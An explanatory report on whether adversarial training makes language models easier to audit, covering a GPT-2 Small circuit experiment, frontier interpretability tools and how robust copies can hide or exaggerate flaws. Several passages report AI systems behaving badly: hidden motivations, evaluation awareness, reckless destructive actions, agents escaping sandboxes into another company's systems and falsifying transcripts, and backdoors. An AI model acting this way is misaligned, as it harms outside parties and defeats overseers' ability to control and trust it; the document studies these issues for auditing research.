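Latent adversarial training concentrated one model's representation of refusal in fewer directions. An auditor may also need to trace how a model computes a behaviour. In September 2026, Elimadi used GPT-2 Small to run what appears to be the first controlled test of whether adversarial training makes this tracing easier. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) described the robust model slightly better than the standard one. The robust model also had a smaller mechanism, but only for some choices of how complete the explanation had to be.

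### Two versions of the same model

Elimadi started from the public GPT-2 Small model and trained seven versions on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. The standard version learned to predict the next token as usual. The six robust versions minimized a mixture of two losses:

(1 − α) · L_clean + α · L_adv

L_adv is the loss under a ten-step PGD attack that changes the token embeddings by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of their average norm, and α is 0.2 or 0.5.

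Comparing the mechanisms of two models is fair only if both are equally good at the task, since a simpler mechanism may just do less. Elimadi used indirect object identification (IOI), a common test in research on GPT-2. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". All seven versions preferred the right name on at least 99.4% of 1,000 prompts.

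Four robust versions also passed a check for masked gradients. For the main comparison, Elimadi chose the most robust of the four, trained with the 10% budget and an α of 0.5. The attack raised this version's loss by 0.36 and the standard version's by 1.64.

An earlier attempt to train from scratch had failed. After 9.9 billion tokens, the standard model chose the right name only 55.4% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how adversarial training changes a mechanism already learned through ordinary training. Adversarial training from the start might produce a different mechanism.

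### What the sparse autoencoders found

Elimadi trained SAEs on the activations at one point in the second half of each network. Each SAE had a dictionary of 12,288 features and used 32 of them per token on average. The mean squared reconstruction error was 1.1601 for the standard model and 1.1293 for the robust one, or 2.65% lower. The difference is small, but it held across three training runs of each SAE.

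The SAE's error didn't fall steadily as the models became more robust. At each of the three attack budgets, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 made the model more robust but slightly increased the error, though it stayed below the standard model's.

The number of active features changed more. The standard model had 1,612 SAE features active at the names and the final token of the IOI prompts, and the robust one had 1,196, a drop of 26%. Elimadi then estimated how much each feature affected the answer. It took 343 features to account for 90% of the total effect in the standard model and 276 in the robust one, so an analyst would have about a fifth fewer to inspect.

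As with Gorton and Lewis's image classifiers, the robust model's activations might be easier to reconstruct simply because they vary in fewer directions. Elimadi's measurements give this some support. When the directions are ranked by how much the activations vary along them, the hundredth direction has roughly 12% of the tenth's variance in the standard model and 10% in the robust one. Elimadi presents this as evidence that the improvement isn't an artefact of the SAEs.

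### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network's computational graph that carries out one behaviour. GPT-2 Small's graph has 156 main nodes, of which 144 are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 are MLPs, which process each token's activations separately. Each node adds its output to a running total that later nodes take as input. An edge is one node's contribution to another's input, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges.

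Activation patching tests whether an edge affects the model's answer. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with the two names swapped. The researcher then repeats the clean run with one edge's value replaced by its value from the corrupted run, and measures how much the answer changes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this takes a separate run for every edge, so large models need a method that requires fewer runs.

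Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient:

estimated change in loss = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z and z′ are the values the edge carries in the clean and corrupted runs, and ∇L measures how the loss responds to small changes in the receiving node's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used these estimates to find circuits by ranking the edges and keeping the top k.

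The estimate can be badly wrong because a gradient describes only small changes. If the loss is flat near the clean value but rises steeply further away, an important edge can score zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) reduced this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Elimadi used their method, EAP-IG, with five points.

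To test a circuit, the researcher keeps the clean values on its k edges and gives every other edge its corrupted value. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains:

F(k) = [ Y(circuit) − Y(corrupt) ] / [ Y(clean) − Y(corrupt) ]

For IOI, Y is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Suppose Y is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A circuit with 90% faithfulness closes 90% of the gap of 8, bringing Y to 3.2. The right name still scores higher, but part of the original difference in scores depends on edges outside the circuit. A threshold of 90% doesn't mean the circuit gets 90% of prompts right.

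### How many edges an analyst would have to inspect

Elimadi tested circuits on 200 IOI prompts and recorded the first edge count at which a circuit reached each threshold. The table's last two columns show how long an analyst would need at one minute per edge.

| Faithfulness | Edges, standard | Edges, robust | Hours, standard | Hours, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 8.5 | 16.7 |
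| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 266.7 | 33.3 |

At 70%, the robust model would take the analyst an extra day. At 90% it would save 50 hours, and at 95% it would save 233 hours, or almost six working weeks. In practice, few analysts would try to read 16,000 edges, which is about half the network. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that were at least 85% faithful and contained 1–2% of the edges, which would be about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 Small.

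The edge counts are also imprecise, because Elimadi tested only a few sizes, each about twice the one before. A result of 1,000 means that 512 edges were too few and 1,000 were enough. The true counts behind the tie at 85% could therefore differ almost twofold, and the reduction at 90% could be anywhere from about twofold to almost eightfold.

The faithfulness at each size shows a smaller gap between the models:

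| Edges kept | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32% | 73% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| Robust | 20% | 61% | 91% | 97% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

With 1,000 edges, an analyst would explain only four percentage points more of the behaviour in the robust model than in the standard one. The standard model's faithfulness hardly changes between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small change in its scores would greatly change how many edges it needs to reach 90%. At 2,000 edges it was one point short. The robust model reached 97% at 2,000 edges but fell to 92% at 4,000. For a circuit that stays above 95% as more edges are added, the robust model needs 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, a twofold saving instead of an eightfold one.

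Elimadi also calculated the area under each faithfulness curve, which favours the standard model by 0.87 to 0.60. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the maximum area is about 10.4, not 1, and very small subgraphs count heavily. About two thirds of the gap comes from subgraphs with at most 128 edges, none of which recovered more than 13% of the behaviour, so the area is weak evidence about circuits worth studying.

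### A possible error in the scale

The scores of the smallest subgraphs are hard to reconcile with the formula. If only one edge keeps its clean value, the network is almost entirely corrupted, so F should normally be close to 0. But on IOI, subgraphs of one, two and four edges all scored −0.97 in the standard model and −0.98 in the robust one. Elimadi suggests that negative scores come from edges that push the model away from the right answer. This may explain some of them, but it is unlikely to explain why all three sizes scored the same in each model.

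Another explanation is that Elimadi divided Y(circuit) by Y(clean) without subtracting the corrupted baseline. Swapping the names should reverse the model's preference, so a subgraph that does nothing would then score about −1. If so, after converting the scores to the scale of the printed formula, the standard model would need fewer edges at 85% faithfulness (512 against 1,000), and both models would need 1,000 at 90%. At 95%, the robust model would still have the smaller circuit, with 1,000 edges against 4,000 or 8,000, but its advantage would begin at a higher threshold. Elimadi has promised to release the code, which should settle this.

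### A simpler model or an easier one to measure

EAP-IG might also work better on robust models. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to the way the later parts of the network respond to a change. For a change δ in an activation, the error is approximately

½ · δᵀHδ

H describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. If the later part of the network responded linearly, H would be zero and the estimate exact. Adversarial training tends to make a model respond more smoothly, so it may reduce the estimate's error. EAP-IG would then rank the robust model's edges more accurately and need fewer of them to reach 90%, even if the two models' smallest possible circuits were the same size.

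Evidence suggests that EAP-IG ranks edges poorly on this task. Hanna and colleagues found that its IOI circuits in ordinary GPT-2 Small levelled off at about 60% faithfulness, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 80%. Researchers could check Elimadi's result by using activation patching on both models. This is feasible for such a small network, since Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exact effects for its edges on the same task. For larger models, Zhang and Wang offer a check that needs less computation, a reliability score that divides the estimated error by the estimated effect.

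An auditor would benefit from a circuit that is easier to find, whatever the reason. But if the benefit comes from the tool, a better tool might provide it without retraining the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that changing only the discovery method produced language-model circuits with up to 80% fewer edges at the same or higher accuracy. The robust model's reduction was 75% at 90% faithfulness.

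Elimadi tried one other method, EAP-GP. Its areas on IOI were −0.97 for the standard model and −0.70 for the robust one, the opposite order from EAP-IG. Both results are so poor that Elimadi couldn't rule out a bug. They are weak evidence about which model is simpler, but they do show that the comparison can depend on the method.

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers test it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported that the original IOI circuit, which was found by hand, recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) obtained scores from below 0% to above 100% by making other reasonable choices in the test, such as replacing activations with values from a corrupted prompt instead of the averages used in the original test. Elimadi tested both models the same way,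 so the comparison is fair, but another test could give a larger or smaller gap.

The choice of prompts could also affect the result. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts, pairs of circuits shared an average of 56% of the edges that appeared in either one. Two circuits of 1,000 edges with that overlap would have about 720 in common. The number of edges may be more stable than which edges they are, but Elimadi used only one set of 200 prompts and so couldn't check this. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples.

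Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that GPT-2 Small also uses different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task. Elimadi's prompts mixed two name orders, so each measured circuit may combine several smaller ones. Perhaps the standard model needs so many edges because it handles the wordings separately, while the robust model reuses the same edges. That reuse would be a real simplification, and measuring the circuit for each wording separately would reveal it.

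### The other robust models and a second corpus

The result recurred, which is Elimadi's best evidence that it was not a fluke. All four robust models that passed the masking check needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges at 90% faithfulness and 2,000 at 95%. Elimadi then trained another pair on FineWeb, a different collection of web text. The standard model in that pair needed 4,000 edges at 90% and 8,000 at 95%, while the robust one needed 1,000 and 2,000.

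The smaller circuits are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all these comparisons used the same network, task and discovery method, so the doubts about EAP-IG remain. Elimadi also didn't train a control version with random perturbations of the same size, so it is unclear whether the smaller circuits require adversarial training or would result from any noise in the embeddings.

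The sweep also shows that SAE results can't replace measurements of circuit size, because a model can have fewer active features without having a smaller circuit. As the models became more robust, the average number of active features on IOI fell from about 1,600 to about 1,180. Yet six of the seven models needed 1,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness, and the seventh, a robust model, needed 2,000.

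The two measures differ because an SAE feature is part of what the model represents at one point, while an edge connects two whole components and may carry many features at once. A circuit with fewer edges could still be hard to understand if each edge carried more information. Elimadi didn't test whether people could explain either model's circuit.

### The task on which the robust model did worse

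Elimadi also tested the Greater-Than task. Given "The siege lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. The score is the probability the model gives to valid endings minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. The standard model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, and across the sweep the score generally fell as robustness rose.

At 95% faithfulness, the robust model again needed fewer edges, 2,000 compared with 8,000. Elimadi doesn't count this as support, because a model that performs worse on a task may need a smaller circuit for it. Both models first reached 90% faithfulness with 256 edges, so the robust model's clear advantage at that level comes from a single task.

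The lower score also raises doubt about how well the models are matched on IOI. Every model's accuracy on IOI was close to 100%, but accuracy can miss a moderate loss of ability because a model can rank the right name first by a much smaller margin and still count as correct. Matching the models on that margin as well as on accuracy would be a stricter control.

No replication or published critique of the experiment seems to have appeared yet. Related studies of robust networks, such as those by Abbas and colleagues and by Bereska and colleagues, examined representations instead of circuits. According to Elimadi, the closest earlier work on circuits located the components of an unmodified GPT-2 Small that attacks affect, but did not compare the model with a robust version.

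*Interpretability in the Wild* suggests a more practical test. Its team found that the IOI circuit works partly by detecting which name appears twice. They therefore added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When they repeated the other name, it did so only 0.4% of the time. Researchers could give analysts the circuits of a standard and a robust model and see which helps them predict more failures of this kind.

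## The gap between these results and frontier language models

Elimadi's experiment traced how GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, chooses between two names. Abbas and colleagues studied refusal in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The largest current models have trillions, and the developers of frontier models, the most capable ones available, need to know whether a system that works on its own for hours has aims it doesn't reveal.

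Adversarial training may have the opposite effect in larger models than in small ones. Bereska and colleagues found that it can add features or remove them, depending on how much capacity a network has for its task.

Matching the abilities of a robust model and a standard one is also harder when the models can do thousands of things, because adversarial training might weaken a few abilities that nobody checks while leaving most intact.

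### Looking for a disposition instead of a trigger

The planted flaws in the image studies were mostly stickers, textures and objects that changed a label. AI laboratories worry more about misalignment, meaning aims or habits that the developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses pervasive misalignment separately from context-dependent misalignment. A backdoor is an extreme case of the context-dependent kind. Anthropic acknowledges that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. One Anthropic system card, a document published with a new model, lists tests of whether the model can deliberately take an action very rarely or hide a password.

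Some flaws have no trigger for an auditor to recover. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one hidden motivation that drives dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts an audit as successful only if the auditor finds the motivation behind all these behaviours. An auditor could collect fifty prompts that produce chocolate recipes and still not know why the model adds chocolate.

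Flaws that nobody planted can be equally diffuse. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The image experiments provide little evidence about whether robust training would make such a disposition easier to see.

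### Why feature synthesis doesn't carry over to text

Feature visualization builds a picture through hundreds of small gradient steps, but text can't be changed in such small steps. An auditor can take them through a language model's embeddings instead, but replacing the resulting embeddings with the nearest real tokens may destroy the effect. Searching through real tokens, as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attacks do, avoids this problem but often produces strings of word fragments and punctuation that mean nothing to a reader.

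One remedy is to reward fluency. If a(x) is a unit's activation on a prompt x of n tokens, the search can maximize

a(x) + (λ/n) · log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt, and λ sets how much fluency counts. Suppose a string of gibberish activates the unit at 12, with an average log probability of −9 per token, while a readable sentence activates it at 8, with an average of −3. The gibberish scores higher when λ = 0.5 (7.5 versus 6.5), but the sentence scores higher when λ = 1 (5 versus 3).

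The fluency term plays the same role as an image prior and has the same weakness, since a prompt may read well because of the term and not because of the unit. The term also makes certain backdoors harder for an auditor to find. If the trigger is a random string, like a password, the search will penalize the prompt the auditor needs.

A second language model can also write the prompts, so that they are readable from the start. The PAIR attack and the text-opening tool that worked best in *AuditBench* both do this. Neither uses the target model's gradients, so a robust model's cleaner gradients wouldn't help them.

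A robust model might help GCG-style searches, because its gradients should be a better guide to useful tokens if it responds more smoothly. But the perturbations in Elimadi's training were much smaller than the embedding shift from a typical token swap. Gibberish also consists of legitimate tokens, so training against small shifts in the embeddings doesn't directly teach a model to ignore it.

None of Elimadi's three measures involved synthesized prompts, so that experiment doesn't answer the question. Researchers could settle it by running the same search, with the same fluency term, on a standard and a robust model and comparing how well each model's prompts help people predict which sentences will activate a unit.

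### How laboratories audit frontier models now

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from the work that smaller circuits would help most. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic on December 3. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into components, but it now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

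Lindsey explains that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team also investigates misbehaviour after it happens, which often depends on what the model represented internally when it acted. Both concerns make readable activations more valuable. But a team that needs results within 18 months has to work mostly with the models its lab already trains.

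Part of the auditing is automated and looks only at behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes one such tool, Petri, and an update that added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, so that models would be less likely to recognize them as tests. Anthropic also found that its audits can catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly.

Other tools examine the activations. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview and used gradients to find the features that most affected its behaviour. They gave these features labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

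An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored the internal evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects an internal state to a concrete choice. On this scale, 43% of transcripts showed the model treating the situation as a test and acting on that, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. An auditor who detects an internal state still doesn't know how the model would have behaved without it.

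### Translating activations into text

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), produces explanations that people can read without training in interpretability. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a passage of text z. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces

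E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The team first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which explained about 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 60–80%. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be readable or true. It stays readable because of this starting point and a penalty on drifting away from it.

The explanations helped researchers audit Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and references to a user whose first language was Russian kept appearing in the explanations. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

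The team also tested whether an explanation described something the model used. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to mention a mouse, turned the original and edited explanations back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

An AI auditor without access to the training data usually failed the auditing game with the hidden motivation. It won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

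NLAs also invent details. They might name a king who doesn't appear in a text about his dynasty, though they usually get the general theme right. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. NLAs also write hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining one layer's activations across a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens.

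Sometimes nobody examines the activations at all. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, although the agents had looked for ways to falsify them. The investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Their 91-page report never uses the word "activation". They couldn't query the main model, so a more interpretable one wouldn't have helped them without that access.

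### Which of these tools would a robust model help?

Behavioural auditing agents have the least to gain from adversarial training because they don't examine the model's internals. They could even do worse on a robust copy that refuses too many requests, as Merzouk and colleagues' model did.

SAEs could benefit more, since they described Elimadi's robust model slightly better than the standard one. Choosing features by gradient might also become more reliable if the robust model responded more smoothly. But an auditor would need to train new SAEs on the robust model and then show that their features also explain the model people use.

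The clearest candidate may be the Jacobian lens, another tool from Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of gradients showing how small changes in each activation would change each part of a later result. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text to read out the concepts a model represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. For example, if nine positions give an entry of 1 and a tenth gives −20, the average is −1.1, which has the wrong sign.

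Adversarial training might reduce this noise, though no one working on the lens suggests it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey changed the lens rather than the model. Their version groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They describe the result as preliminary, but it is the baseline a robust model would have to beat.

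The effect of adversarial training on NLAs is hard to predict. If robust activations varied in fewer ways, a short text might describe them more completely, and the reconstruction score would rise. But the score would also rise if the model represented less. Researchers would therefore need to train NLAs on a standard model and a matched robust one, then compare how accurate the reconstructions are, how often the explanations are false, and how often auditors succeed.

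### The adversarial training laboratories already do

Frontier developers already train their models against attacks. In 2025, Google DeepMind described how it made Gemini more resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user. The company used automated attacks to generate such instructions, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request.

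Behavioural adversarial training teaches the model which instructions to follow, and the malicious ones may be fluent. The argument that robust models rely on human-recognizable features is about changes too small to alter an input's meaning, so it gives little reason to expect this kind of training to make the model's internals clearer.

Google DeepMind measured how often attacks succeeded and whether Gemini kept its general abilities. It didn't measure the effect on interpretability, and no other laboratory seems to have published that measurement. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark, but comparing it with other models couldn't isolate how that resistance affects interpretability, because the models differ in many other ways. A laboratory could measure the effect by keeping a copy of a model from just before adversarial training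 and running the same SAEs, NLAs and auditing agents on both versions. This would take little extra training compute.

Developers also protect models with separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers. The company completed the system in October 2026 and compared it with the results of its public bug bounties. Training the classifiers on the attacks it finds could harden them, but would leave the main model's weights, and so its internals, unchanged.

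### What norm-bounded training would cost

Elimadi's recipe needs ten attack steps, one update on clean text and one on attacked text. By the formula for image classifiers, this takes 2 × 10 + 3 + 3 = 26 units of compute, compared with 3 for ordinary training. Using the recipe throughout pretraining would therefore take about 8.7 times as much compute as ordinary pretraining.

A laboratory could instead add a short adversarial stage at the end of pretraining. A stage with 1% as many tokens as pretraining would use 8.7% as much computation. If it replaced ordinary training on the last 1% of tokens, the net increase would be 7.7%. Using three attack steps instead of ten would reduce the computation per token from 8.7 times that of ordinary training to 4 times. Running the attack on a pruned copy of the model saved He and colleagues about 20% of the computation per training step. If that saving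 carried over, it would reduce the 8.7 to about 7.

No one knows whether 1% would be enough. Elimadi used a billion tokens for 124 million parameters, or about 8 tokens per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of pretraining data, 1% of the data is 200 billion tokens, or 2 per parameter. Matching Elimadi's ratio would take about 800 billion tokens, which is 4% of the data, and would use 35% of the budget. No one has shown that this is the right ratio to match, and a larger model might need fewer tokens per parameter.

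These figures cover only training to predict text. Frontier models also go through later training, including reinforcement learning, which could undo some of the effect. The loss of ability may matter more to a developer than the extra computation. Elimadi's robust model was much worse at continuing dates, and a laboratory would have to train a larger model to make up for such losses.

### Weight-sparse transformers as an alternative

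A developer willing to change training to make a model easier to read could instead use methods designed for that purpose. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models, trained at OpenAI, in which most weights are exactly zero. After each update, the researchers kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

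The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a target. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The complete circuit for closing a string had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

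Gao and colleagues then explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. One determines how many brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model output too few closing brackets. The model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

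| | Adversarial training (Elimadi) | Weight-sparse training (Gao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | About 8.7 times normal | 100–1,000 times normal for the same ability |
| Compute for use | Normal | 100–1,000 times normal for the same ability |
| Largest model tested | 124 million parameters | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters |
| Reduction in circuit size | 4 times at 90% faithfulness, on one task | About 16 times at equal loss, averaged over 20 tasks |
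| Circuits explained by people | None | Three |

The reductions aren't directly comparable, because an edge in Elimadi's graph connects whole components, while an edge in a sparse model is a single weight. Nine single-weight edges are also far easier to read than 1,000 connections between attention heads. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people or programs can explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

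Sparse training takes too much compute to use on frontier models, whereas a robust model takes no more compute to run than a standard one. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier ability, and propose using them to study ordinary models. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Changing the type of quotation mark encoded in the sparse model's activations made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. They also suggest building sparse models for narrow but important areas such as deception, so that researchers would not have to explain everything a frontier model does.

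Both kinds of special training may be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that ordinary improvements in architecture have already made individual neurons legible. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception-V1, an old image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after newer architectural features were added, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata also reports understanding most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The essay is informal and presents its argument as a working hypothesis, and understanding individual neurons is still far from finding a model's hidden motivations. But many of the standard networks that looked less clear than robust ones, such as ResNet-50 and GPT-2 Small, are old designs, and adversarial training might improve the interpretability of a recent architecture much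 less.

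## How robust training can mislead an auditor, and how to test for it

An auditor who relies on robust training can reach the wrong verdict, even if the training makes a model easier to read. The risk is greatest when the auditor studies a robust copy while people use the original, because the two can have different flaws. A trial with planted flaws could measure how often auditors reach wrong verdicts and whether the benefits of robust training outweigh its drawbacks.

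### Flaws that disappear from the copy

An auditor who finds nothing in a robust copy can't conclude that the original is clean, because adversarial training may have removed the flaw. Small differences in the training settings can determine whether it does. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* describes CIFAR-10 networks trained on poisoned images, with a small checkerboard patch as the trigger. After adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255, the patch still triggered the backdoor every time. With a budget of 16/255, it almost never did. An auditor who chose the larger budget to get clearer pictures would have had no backdoor to find in the robust copy.

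The training data for those networks included poisoned images throughout adversarial training. An auditor would normally fine-tune a copy on clean images, which makes the copy even less likely to keep a backdoor.

Flaws that depend on faint patterns are especially likely to disappear from a robust copy of a model. Suppose a hospital's classifier detects pneumonia partly from a faint texture that one scanner leaves on its images. A robust copy might ignore the texture and rely on the lungs, so its visualizations would look sensible. The deployed classifier would still fail at hospitals with other scanners. The auditor should run both models on images from several scanners and study the cases where their answers differ, since disagreement is one warning sign of such a flaw.

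A flaw can also fade because the language model has lost an ability the flaw requires. For example, the robust GPT-2 Small was much worse than the standard one at continuing dates, so a hidden behaviour that depended on comparing dates might have weakened too.

If a known trigger stops working in the copy, the flaw may be gone or only dormant. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that might help to tell which. It fine-tunes a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form tends to learn it with fewer parameters trained. One Qwen model was known to claim falsely, on rare prompts, that it had run code. Training only 5% of a small set of added parameters produced these false claims at 64% of the level reached by training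 all of them. For two behaviours the model wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%.

The method needs examples of the behaviour, so it can't find a flaw nobody has thought of. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it gives false alarms or misses a flaw. They tested it on *AuditBench* models trained not to confess, but not on models that had received norm-bounded adversarial training.

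### Flaws that are stronger in the copy

Robust training can also make a flaw worse. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks. The robust classifiers relied on backgrounds more than standard ones did, especially after training with an ℓ2 budget.

A simple linear model shows why robust training can favor using the background. Suppose an object and its background each provide one number, the two numbers are always equal, and the model's weights on them must add up to 1. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, an attacker can shift the output by up to ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. That length is 1 if all the weight is on the object, and √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 if the weight is split equally. The same attack therefore shifts the output 29% less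 when the model also uses the background, because the attacker has to spread the budget over both numbers.

Suppose a linear model scores a photograph using two numbers, one for the object and one for the background. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the two numbers are equal, that sum is 1 whether the model puts all its weight on the object or splits it between the two, so splitting doesn't make the model more robust. If the background's number is three times the object's, a weight of one third on the background gives the same score as a weight of 1 on the object, and the attack shifts the score only a third as far. Real backgrounds don't always match the object, so a model has to balance this protection against mistakes on unusual photographs.

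An auditor might therefore find that a robust copy recognizes boats mainly by the water around them and report a flaw that is much weaker in the original. The auditor couldn't tell this from the pictures, since water is as easy to recognize as a boat. The auditor can check by pasting boats onto other backgrounds and counting the errors each model makes.

### Changes the training didn't cover

Robustness to one kind of change may not extend to others. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* compares training on pixel attacks with training on spatial attacks, which move pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Spatial training nearly eliminated the checkerboard backdoor while keeping clean accuracy at about 84%, but it worked poorly against a backdoor triggered by a picture blended faintly into the whole image. Training on pixel attacks with an ℓ∞ budget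 of only 4/255 cut the blended trigger's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%.

An auditor should therefore record which changes a robust model resists and separately test others, such as warping, rotation and colour shifts. Training against more kinds of change won't necessarily help the audit. When the same team trained against both pixel and spatial attacks, the average success rate of seven backdoor triggers on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.4%. That helps protect users, but it would leave the auditor a copy with hardly any working backdoors.

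### Clear evidence that is false

A readable picture may not describe what the model does. The doughnut picture, for example, was for a unit that responded to feathers. An auditor can check a picture by using it to make a prediction and testing that prediction on the deployed model.

Language models can also mislead auditors by fluently confessing to flaws nobody gave them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) describes pressing an ordinary Llama model to name its hidden goal. In 9% of answers, the model described something close to making users emotionally attached to it, although nobody had planted that behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models more honest by adding a direction to their activations. The altered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditing agent's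 success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. If a robust model confesses more readily than a standard one, researchers need to check whether a robust model with no planted flaw also confesses.

### Models trained not to reveal their behaviour

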